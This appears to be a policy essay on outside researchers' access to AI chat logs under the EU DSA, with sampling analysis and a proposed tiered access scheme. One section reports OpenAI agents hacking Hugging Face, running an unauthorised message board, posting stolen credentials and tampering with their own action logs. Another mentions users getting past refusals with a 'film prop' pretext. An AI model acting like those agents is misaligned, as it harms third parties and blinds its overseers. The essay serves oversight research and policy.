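The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, without a lawsuit. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. The duties that come with the designation, including giving researchers access to data, apply from January 2027.

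Article 40(12) of the DSA lets researchers, including those at non-profit groups, get data that is already public on a service, such as posts and comments on a social network. Little on ChatGPT is public except the chats that users share by link, which researchers have already been collecting.

Only "vetted researchers" can use Article 40(4) to get access to non-public data. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using this route to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

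### How a researcher applies

Suppose a sociologist in Vienna wants to study how ChatGPT answers people who, like the baker, say they drink before work. Article 40 sets out the procedure, and the Commission added more detailed rules in a delegated act in July 2025.

1. She applies through the Commission's online portal. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. She must also explain why she needs this data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to people's mental well-being, and commit to publishing her results free of charge.
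2. The decision belongs to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, of the country where the company has its EU base. OpenAI's is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides. She may send her application to the Austrian coordinator instead, but it can only give an initial assessment.
3. The Irish coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it agrees, it grants her vetted status for this project alone and sends OpenAI a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the deadline and the form of access.
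4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, and must propose another way to meet the purpose of the request.
5. The coordinator has another 15 days to rule on OpenAI's proposal. If they still disagree, the delegated act provides for mediation.

The sociologist could wait until late April for a decision on an application filed on January 4, 2027, but would not need a friendly contact at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI could object to

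Under Article 40, a company can seek changes to a data request only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

Users' privacy, OpenAI's main argument in New York, is not a separate ground for objecting. The coordinator has to consider it before sending the request, because EU data protection law still applies to the researcher and the company. OpenAI might argue that its users' chats count as "confidential information". ChatGPT is the first generative AI service under these rules, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so regulators have no earlier chatbot case to follow.

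The first ground may become more important. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to encrypt messages so that its staff could not read them. If it does, it could truthfully tell a coordinator that it cannot supply the text.

The security ground matters most for misuse research. Logs of people who got around ChatGPT's safeguards would show others how to do the same, and Anthropic withheld such material from its partners for that reason. But OpenAI must offer an alternative that still serves the research, so it might have to propose a secure research environment or remove the working instructions from the transcripts.

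The delegated act leaves the choice of safeguards to the coordinator, which can require a secure research environment if the data is sensitive. The environment's operator must prevent unauthorised reading, copying or removal of data, give each researcher an individual account limited to the data in the request, and keep records of access. The operator must also provide enough computing power for the research, so a company could not comply by offering a machine too slow to search the logs.

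The act sets no minimum group size and does not require differential privacy, so the Irish regulator would have to decide how much of the baker's message the sociologist may read and what she may publish.

### Search, or every chat?

It is unclear whether the designation covers all of ChatGPT or only its search function. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate its functions. They compare it with Snapchat, whose designation covers its social network but not its private messages. If regulators treat ChatGPT the same way, the sociologist might get conversations in which ChatGPT looked up alcohol clinics, but not the baker's conversation, because ChatGPT could answer the baker without searching. Most requests for fake bank letters would also be unavailable.

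The argument for wider coverage starts from Article 34, which requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be a related system. If it is, a researcher could ask for ordinary chats, since Article 40(4) covers research into the same risks. The comparison with Snapchat is also imperfect, because Snapchat's messages pass between two people, while OpenAI's model writes half of every ChatGPT conversation. The user's half, however, can be as private as a message to a friend.

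Even the narrow reading would be awkward to apply, because ChatGPT can search the web for one answer and not for the next. If the baker described the drinking first and asked for a nearby clinic three messages later, the coordinator would have to decide whether the search meant the earlier messages were covered too.

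## Which misuse and safety questions does each kind of access answer?

A regulator deciding how much of a chat log a researcher may read has to know what the researcher is asking. Somebody who counts fake bank letters may never need to read one, while somebody who investigates why an AI agent attacked a company needs every step of its run. Six questions cover most of what misuse and safety researchers want to know:

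| Question | Records that could answer it | Closest route today |
|---|---|---|
| How common is a known misuse? | Counts from a large random sample, with some text to check the counting | Tools such as Anthropic Insights |
| What does new misuse look like? | Text or detailed descriptions of rare conversations | Companies' threat reports |
| How does one actor behave over weeks? | All of an account's conversations, under a lasting code | Companies' threat reports |
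| Are a company's published claims true? | Records that outsiders choose or can check for gaps | Lawsuits, invited investigations and perhaps, from 2027, EU data requests |
| Why did an agent misbehave? | Full transcripts with the model's reasoning, and the model itself | Invited investigations |
| Does one actor use several companies' models? | Accounts linked across companies | None for outsiders |

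### What a random sample misses

Each of Anthropic's partners received results from about 250,000 conversations, which is plenty for studying a common misuse. If one conversation in 1,000 asks for a fake bank letter, the sample should contain about 250 such requests, and usually between 220 and 280.

If a new kind of fraud appears in one conversation in 100,000, the sample of 250,000 would contain 2.5 cases on average. Each conversation has a 0.99999 chance of not being this fraud, so the chance that the sample contains none is 0.99999^250,000, or about 8%. The sample will probably include the fraud, but two or three conversations are too few to show a pattern.

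A minimum group size would also hide this fraud. If the tool drops any group of fewer than 50 conversations (an illustrative figure), a pattern must occur in about 1 in 5,000 conversations to be expected to appear in a sample of 250,000. The fraud is 20 times rarer than that. The company would have to analyse five million conversations to expect 50 examples, and the count would still fall short of 50 nearly half the time. Anthropic's tool also requires a minimum number of accounts, so one fraudster could not fill a group, even with many conversations. Anthropic plans to raise these minimums, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare misuse.

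Researchers can avoid the grouping by asking Claude a question with fixed answers, such as whether the user wants a fake bank letter. But if Claude wrongly answered yes for one harmless conversation in 1,000, the sample would produce about 250 false alarms alongside 2.5 real cases of the rare fraud, making the published count about 100 times too high. Someone would have to read some of the conversations to correct it, so even a simple count of rare misuse requires access to text.

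### Starting from flagged conversations

Anthropic advises researchers who study harms to group only conversations already flagged by a separate classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories such as "possible fraud" and "harmless".

Suppose 500 of 50 million conversations involve the new fraud, and the classifier flags 500,000 conversations, including 400 of those 500. A random sample of 250,000 flagged conversations should then contain about 200 cases, four times the minimum group size. A random sample of the same size from all 50 million would contain 2.5 on average.

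However, the researcher sees only what the classifier recognises. Suppose 400 of the 500 fraudsters ask plainly and the classifier catches 380 of them, while the other 100 disguise the request as a scene for a film and the classifier catches 20. The sample would contain about 190 plain requests and 10 disguised ones. Disguised requests make up a fifth of the fraud but only a twentieth of the sample, and if the tool put them in a separate group, it would drop that group. The researcher might conclude that almost nobody disguises requests, even though disguised requests evade the classifier far more often than plain ones.

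Checking the unflagged conversations at random would hardly help. Only 100 of those 49.5 million involve the fraud, so a sample of 250,000 would contain half a case on average. Checking extra conversations that the classifier scored just below its cut-off would work better, but it would still miss any fraud disguised well enough to look completely harmless.

The researcher also needs to know how many conversations the classifier flagged. If the 200 cases came from half of the flagged conversations, the researcher can estimate 400 cases in the whole 50 million, or 1 in 125,000, which is close to the true rate. The researcher can't estimate how common the fraud is from the 200 cases without knowing the number flagged.

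### What the companies' investigators publish

Companies' threat reports are the public's best source on new kinds of misuse, because the companies' investigators can read conversations and follow accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through its detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and write daily reports. These reports gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final payment. A group description such as "writing romantic messages" would not reveal how the scam was organised.

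The report gives much weaker evidence about scale. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not verify this, and workers have reason to exaggerate to a boss.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including espionage, scams and attempts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic warns that these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases it found, so readers can learn what kinds of misuse are possible but not how common they are.

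In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on who the attacker was, how much Claude had helped, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

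The researchers present this as evidence that more attackers are using AI and that their actions are becoming more dangerous. But the figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of attackers using AI grew. The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned. They were chosen because investigators had enough detail about them, which probably favours long and elaborate attacks.

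Better detection could also raise the share of higher-risk cases, as the researchers acknowledge. Imagine that 100 higher-risk and 200 low-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches half of each group at first, 50 of its 150 cases are higher-risk, or 33%. If it later catches all 100 higher-risk attackers and 80 of the others, the share is 56%, although the attackers have not changed. Guru and colleagues answer that the requests themselves changed, with attackers increasingly asking for help inside networks they had already broken into. But investigators would also have found more of these requests if they had become better at spotting them. An outsider could separate the two explanations by running the same classifier over both halves of the log.

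### Forty letters from one account

A fraudster who asks for forty bank letters in a week is very hard to detect in a random sample of conversations. If a study samples one conversation in 200, there is an 82% chance that it includes none of the forty and less than a 2% chance that it includes two or more. Even if it included two, the published totals would not link them.

The company could instead sample accounts. If it took every conversation from one account in 200, it would analyse about as much text and would see all forty letters from any fraudster in the sample. Anthropic does not offer this. Each study draws a new random sample, and the company says it would have to revisit its privacy assessment if it supported research that follows people over time. This caution is reasonable because a long record is much easier to trace to a person than a single chat.

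In Guru and colleagues' study, Anthropic summarised everything it had observed each banned account doing, so the researchers could compare whole attacks, which isolated conversations would not have allowed. The typical account used Claude for 16 different hacking techniques, but the number of techniques was a poor guide to an account's risk score. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

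Even a lasting code tracks an account rather than the person using it. In one case from Anthropic's September report, hackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the log, the hackers' requests would appear under the same code as the company's ordinary work. Any study of accounts would need a way to detect that the user had changed.

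### Six days at OpenAI

To find out why an agent misbehaved, a researcher needs to see what it did, what it could see at the time and what reasoning it wrote down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine such records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they received and on what terms.

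They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.

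OpenAI set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

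Privacy explains little of this control. The transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests, so they contained no customers' chats. The investigators attribute many of the redactions to intellectual property. Companies could therefore share records of their own agents' tests without most of the masking that chat logs need. They would still have to remove stolen material, such as the Hugging Face credentials that one agent posted on the message board.

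With this access, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. By tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them, they could read the reasoning behind each step. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

They could not test that explanation by experimenting on the main model, for example by changing the instructions and checking whether the agents still attacked. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside evaluators' access into access to the model, information about it, and time. In those terms, METR had a lot of information, no access to the main model and little time. The paper mentions evaluations that last more than 20 working days.

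### How the first sample misled

The investigation is also a real example of the bias in flagged samples. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators tested the set by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI's more detailed search traced six, and a larger check suggested the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

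OpenAI then ran a much simpler search for every agent that had touched the message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. With these added, the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. The original set had left out most of the activity, even though the people who provided it knew the incident well and were trying to help.

The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. FINRA can make a similar check on trades between two dealers, since both must report them. Chat logs seldom have a second record, except when users donate their conversations to projects such as the one at Rutgers. Without one, an outsider who receives a sample from a company has to trust the company that nothing is missing.

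On the last visit, the investigators also found that agents had tampered with the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts. One agent ran a command that should have returned the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead. The cases they found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. A trader can place misleading orders but normally cannot edit the exchange's record of them. Safety researchers who study capable agents may need logs that the agents cannot access.

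The transcripts were also hard to read because many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. About 5% of the agents on the board ran on the same model. The investigators found that, when reviewing transcripts, the model often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing, and once failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive.

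OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it ran to 37 pages and covered the attack and the events before and after it. The METR team had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. METR's work therefore supports OpenAI's account of the attack, but not of how the company responded.

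### One fraudster, several companies

US regulators can use the Consolidated Audit Trail to follow one customer's stock orders across different brokers. No outside body can follow one person's AI use across different companies' chatbots. A fraudster who wants forty bank letters can ask four companies' chatbots for ten each, and each company will see only its own ten requests.

Threat reports suggest that skilled actors use more than one AI model. In 2025, OpenAI confirmed it had disrupted an actor that Anthropic had also flagged, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, said investigators get "just a glimpse" of how such actors use any one model.

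OpenAI's February report describes a clearer case. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status report named a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators then found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot.

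The user's other reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models, but OpenAI could not confirm the experiments. OpenAI learned of the wider operation only because the user returned for help with the paperwork. A researcher who counted refusals in ChatGPT's log would have concluded that the safeguards worked.

The companies do exchange some information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that members of the industry body reached in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have tried it out.

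Members of the Frontier Model Forum may share details of potential attackers under its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. But a romance scammer who uses a chatbot for translation does not obviously fit any of the agreement's three categories. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

The companies have a stronger commercial reason to cooperate against copying than against misuse that harms outsiders, such as a bank that has no seat in the Forum and whose name appears on forged letters. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information about Chinese-linked theft of their technology, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank.

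A law requiring companies to pool their logs would not immediately solve the problem. The audit trail depends on brokers holding each customer's Social Security number, but many chatbot accounts are tied only to an email address, and one person can have several accounts.

Some misuse also leaves no company log. An investor normally needs a broker to buy shares on an exchange, but anyone with a suitable computer can download a model such as Qwen and run it privately. A regulator with every AI company's records would still not see the letters a fraudster wrote with a privately run model.

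## What would a tiered system for AI usage logs look like?

Questions about misuse and safety require very different records, so a single set of rules for all researchers would either expose too much data or give researchers too little. Financial regulators handle this problem with access tiers, and AI companies could do the same. But they can't simply copy the regulators' tiers, because some safeguards that protect traders do little for people who chat with an AI.

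### Which financial safeguards carry over

The verdicts below are a synthesis, based on how each safeguard performed in finance and in tests on chat data.

| Safeguard | Verdict for chat logs | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Mostly fails | Use it only for secrets that expire |
| Caps on displayed size | Need changing | Cap the number of conversations per account |
| Masks that differ by recipient | Need changing | Give each project random codes, and mask names inside the text too |
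| Narrow scope | Carries over | Limit topic and dates, but keep the group of people large |
| Contracts | Need changing | Cover the AI tools that researchers use |
| Test attack before release | Carries over | Use AI agents and people who know the users |
| Controlled rooms | Carry over best | Cut off the internet and restrict AI models |

A 36-month delay like FINRA's would not protect the baker. It would also leave much of the research out of date, because by then fraudsters would have new methods and the company would probably have retired the model. A delay does help with tricks for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, which are less dangerous to publish once the company has blocked them.

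FINRA hides the exact size of very large bond trades by showing them as "5MM+". A company could similarly release at most ten conversations per account and mark heavier users "10+". If a fraudster wrote forty bank letters, a researcher would see ten of them, which is enough to notice ten different banks. The cap would also strengthen differential privacy. With the settings of Google's Gemini study, one person's ten conversations could change the probability of any result by at most a factor of about 1.5.

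Separate codes for each project would stop researchers from using the codes to join their files, although the text itself may still identify people. If an AI model is already rewriting the identifying passages, it could word them slightly differently for each project. A leaked passage would then show which project's copy it came from, even if the leaker had replaced the codes.

Narrowing a release to a small group can make its members easier to identify. For this reason, FINRA left out bonds that few dealers trade. A file of AI usage logs limited to people in Tasmania who write in Hungarian would have the same problem. Restricting the subject and dates is safer than restricting the population.

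A researcher's promise not to identify anyone is no longer enough, because some AI models match records without being asked. The contract should therefore name the models a researcher may use and require a record of what those models search for.

FINRA could measure how often its guesses were right because it had the dealers' names. An AI company could do the same with volunteers who let attackers try to identify them. Anthropic's audit considered only strangers with public information, so some of the attackers should be the volunteers' friends or co-workers. Annamalai and colleagues argue more generally that privacy audits are most informative when auditors assume stronger attackers than seem likely.

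The privacy threshold should depend on how sensitive the subject is. Anthropic points out that narrowing a group to twenty real people matters much less if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship.

### Four tiers

The design below is also a synthesis. Tier 2 comes mainly from Anthropic's pilot, tier 3 from the Bundesbank's research centre and FINRA's academic file, and tier 4 from METR's investigation at OpenAI. The numbers are untested starting points. The custodian is an independent body that would decide who gets access.

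| | Tier 1: public statistics | Tier 2: questions answered in aggregate | Tier 3: redacted transcripts | Tier 4: full incident records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone | Researchers, journalists and non-profits with a written question | Vetted researchers whose institution signs a contract | Named investigators with no financial tie to the company |
| Approval | None | Custodian, within 20 working days | Custodian's panel, with a privacy specialist and a users' representative | Regulator, after a serious incident |
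| Data | Quarterly counts of uses, refusals and bans, for consumer and business accounts | Totals and group descriptions from a sample of conversations or accounts | Up to ten rewritten conversations per account, in a secure research environment | Original transcripts, account details, agents' reasoning and, if possible, the model |
| Output checks | Minimum group size and added noise | The same, plus human review of every description | Staff check everything that leaves | Confidential full report; custodian settles cuts to the public one |
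| Penalties | Fines for a company that publishes false figures | Loss of access | Loss of access for the whole institution, plus damages | Dismissal from the case and prosecution for leaks |

The fines and prosecutions would need new laws. Those laws should make deliberate re-identification an offence at every tier, because a contract does not bind people who steal the logs or read published results.

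Business accounts belong in the first tier because company reports often leave them out. Microsoft has shown that they can be included. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) analysed 105,000 conversations between business users and Microsoft's Copilot in an "eyes-off" environment, where no person could read the chats. Only totals left that environment, after a privacy and compliance review. The study excluded schools, universities and data covered by Microsoft's EU storage rules.

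*WELD* (2025), a dataset about the emotions of a small team at work, has four tiers of access. Anyone can download two weeks of coded records on five people, while the raw video never leaves the partner organisation. Academics with ethics approval get a decision on access within 14 working days. Peer reviewers get a read-only link for 180 days. Tier 3 of a system for AI usage logs should copy this so that someone outside a research team can check its work.

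### One fraud study, tier by tier

Suppose a criminologist in Lisbon wants to know how many people use one company's chatbot to forge bank letters, how they get past its refusals, and whether victims lose money. All the figures in this example are invented.

She starts with the public statistics, which show that the company flagged 60,000 accounts for possible document forgery last quarter. She can see whether that number is rising and compare it with another company's if both use the same definitions. She can't tell how many of the accounts forged anything, because an account that requested a sample bank reference counts the same as one that requested forty forged ones.

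At tier 2 she writes questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether the user wanted a letter in a bank's name and how many banks the user named in one week. An AI model answers them for 5,000 randomly chosen flagged accounts, and finds 300 that asked for letters from at least three banks. She can't yet call these people fraudsters, because a request doesn't always reveal its purpose. CDT gives the example of a user who wants an email about an unpaid debt, which could be for a phishing scam or an awkward conversation with an associate.

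Her panel then gives her tier 3 access to read conversations from 100 of the 300 accounts. Bank names are replaced with Bank 1, Bank 2 and so on. Sixty accounts look fraudulent, and most of the others belong to people who train bank staff or write crime fiction. If these 100 accounts are typical, about 180 of the 5,000 accounts are fraudulent, which suggests roughly 2,200 of the 60,000. Any fraudulent accounts that the company's classifier never flagged would add to that total.

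She also notices that many users, after a refusal, say the letter is a film prop. She is allowed to publish how often this works, but the staff who check her results withhold the exact wording until the company has blocked it.

The criminologist can't learn about victims from the transcripts, because the log ends when the user copies the letter. Then a bank reports that it paid out on a forged letter and gives the regulator a copy. The regulator opens a tier 4 investigation, and the company searches its log for the letter's text. Two named investigators receive the matching account's full records and ask other companies for accounts with the same email address or payment card. They can find out how much the bank lost and whether the fraudster used several chatbots. The criminologist reads their public report like everyone else, so she learns about losses in that case but not in the other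 2,200 or so.

### How published proposals compare

In August 2024, CDT knew of no AI company that had shared usage data with outside researchers. It proposed three ways to provide such data: users could donate it, companies could report on how people use their products, and researchers could get direct access through controlled environments or queries that the company runs.

Part of each has since happened. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) studied ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people agreed to share for payment through the data provider Measure Protocol. The researchers kept the conversations in access-controlled systems and published only aggregates. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish regular usage statistics, and Anthropic's pilot was a version of the company-run query. CDT also noted that EU law might one day treat a chatbot as a search engine, and the European Commission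 did so with ChatGPT in 2026.

CDT's terms for researchers are still a useful test. It said companies should not have the final say over publication and should not stop peer reviewers from seeing the data under safeguards. Anthropic's pilot contracts come close to meeting the first condition, but the reviewers of those studies cannot see the conversations. CDT did not say how much detail each kind of researcher should get.

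The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, argued in August 2026 that summaries are not enough. Clinicians who can study only single sessions cannot see how a chatbot affects somebody over months, so the center wants transcripts that cover long periods, ideally with identifying details removed. Tier 3 would partly meet this need, but its cap of ten conversations would still hinder clinicians. A panel could lift the cap for volunteers who consent.

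Most work on levels of access concerns testing models rather than reading logs. Charnock and colleagues define three levels for outside evaluators:

- AL1: the evaluator can only send requests and read the answers.
- AL2: the evaluator also gets partial access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about it.
- AL3: the evaluator gets full access to the internal workings and comprehensive information.

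Extra information is of little use to evaluators who don't have time to study it. The EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but some evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Logs also take time to analyze, so tiers 3 and 4 should guarantee a minimum period of access.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels to map security risks, including theft of the model, tampering with it and stolen passwords. It rates each risk as low, medium or high for each kind of access, and calls the ratings indicative. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts.

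The RUSI paper does not cover access to users' chats, and the risks it describes mainly concern the model and its developer. An evaluator who leaked the baker's conversation would not fit neatly into any of its categories. The paper's controls would still suit tiers 3 and 4. They include login details that expire automatically, session records, a security check on evaluators before they start, and a duty to destroy data afterwards.

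Neither set of levels replaces the four tiers, because a researcher may need a lot of one kind of access and none of another. The criminologist needs transcripts but no access to the model's internal workings. A tier 4 investigation of an agent should include at least AL1, which METR's investigators lacked for the main model.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends redacting transcripts of agents' test runs and restricting access to them, and says companies should normally release logs from their internal evaluations under the same conditions. These logs would be the easiest place to start, since they usually contain no customer chats.

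### Who should run it

A company that runs its own system can start quickly, because it already has the logs and the staff who understand them. But it can also choose friendly researchers or close the programme. In the Mozilla-supported report *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) warn that AI developers can favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. They cite a finding that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped them get into its programmes.

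Voluntary access can disappear quickly, as it did on social media. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), Twitter, now X, once gave academics free or heavily discounted data, but the cheapest suitable package later cost $42,000 a month for 50 million posts. Meta closed CrowdTangle, an analysis tool that researchers relied on. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) draws a similar lesson from social media. It concludes that companies' voluntary commitments have done little to prevent harm, and calls for laws that also give independent researchers better information.

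A regulator can force a company to cooperate, but it may not protect research. The CFTC's managers shut down its research programme after an exchange's lawyers complained. A government agency that held people's chats would also alarm many users.

An independent custodian avoids some of these problems. *Deriving Benchmarking Datasets from Long-Form Recordings* (2026) separates custodians, who control the raw audio and check that each use respects the participants' consent, from analysts, who see only derived data. But independence doesn't guarantee good access, and a custodian can't release data that the company has left out. The University of Michigan manages access to the Meta Content Library, CrowdTangle's replacement, and NYU's centre reports complaints about data quality and slow applications.

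Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that existing bodies, such as the US National Science Foundation, the EU's AI Office or the national AI safety institutes, could host an independent programme. They also describe a proposed review board that would only advise developers, who could still refuse. When they wrote, the UK's institute had failed to get early access to some models despite companies' promises, so they thought legislation might be necessary.

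The best arrangement, again a synthesis, is probably to divide the work among the company, the custodian and the regulator. The logs should stay on the company's servers, since a second copy would give thieves a second target. The custodian should approve projects, draw the samples and check the results, and the regulator should enforce the custodian's decisions. A levy on AI companies could pay for the custodian, so that no company could cut off its funding.

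The custodian would also need a way to find gaps in the log. It could open ordinary accounts, request forged letters in 200 conversations, and later ask the company to find those conversations. If the company's log had lost 5% of such conversations at random, the chance that all 200 would still be there would be about 1 in 28,000. A company that recognised the test accounts could cheat, so the custodian would have to make them look like everyone else's.

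### Objections

**Consent.** Most people whose chats reached tier 3 would never have agreed to it. For some research, it is possible to ask first. Zaman and Garimella told volunteers that the study was about what AI can infer about users, and held back caste data for a separate study with more safeguards. Participants gave written consent for *RealityTest* (2026), a dataset of questions people ask to find out whether they are talking to an AI. Its text is public, but its voice recordings are reserved for vetted researchers.

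Fraudsters would not volunteer, so a study of fraud cannot depend on consent. Companies could let ordinary users opt out of tier 3 but keep accounts flagged for misuse in the pool. That would be unfair to the crime novelists and bank trainers in the criminologist's sample, who did nothing wrong and could not refuse. The custodian could at least require the company to tell them afterwards and give them a way to complain. Rules for users would not protect Dana, who never used the chatbot.

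Police could turn a system that lets outsiders read chats into a surveillance tool. Companies can already give them some chats. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) compares the policies of six US companies and notes that American law permits disclosure in an emergency but does not require it. The tiered system should not expand this kind of disclosure. Researchers at tier 3 should report an immediate danger only to the custodian, and prosecutors should need a court order for anything at tiers 3 and 4.

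The strength of this reply depends on the law, because a contract cannot stop a court from demanding evidence, as OpenAI's users found out in New York. Deleting each project's files when the project ends would leave less for a court to demand, but the company would still have its own log.

**Trade secrets.** Chat logs can help a competitor copy a model. CDT cites Vicuna, which researchers made in 2023 by training an existing model on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations for about $300. They estimated that it reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The trade-secret objection is therefore serious for bulk releases of transcripts, but much weaker for the criminologist, who can read at most 1,000 conversations and cannot copy them out of the room. The objection is harder to answer for Tier 4, because an agent's unedited reasoning may reveal how the company trained it. The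 custodian should let the company cut passages that could reveal its training methods, but not passages that are only embarrassing, and should publish how many cuts it allowed.

A study of how people got past a chatbot's safeguards could teach others to do the same. Under the tiers, researchers could read the relevant logs but not publish the working details until the company had blocked the method. The same wording might still work on another company's chatbot, so the custodian would also have to warn other companies before publication. The research can also improve the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company passes aggregate findings about violations to the team that enforces its rules.

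**Cost.** Anthropic found its pilot slow and labour-intensive with only three partners. Checking by hand is the main expense at tier 3. At ten minutes each, checking the criminologist's 1,000 conversations would take about four weeks of full-time work before she could read anything. Checking only a random tenth would take two or three days but let more mistakes through. The Consolidated Audit Trail's running costs grew to several times the SEC's estimate, which is a reason not to build everything at once. A custodian could begin with public statistics and a few tier 2 studies, and open tier 3 only when a question required reading the text.
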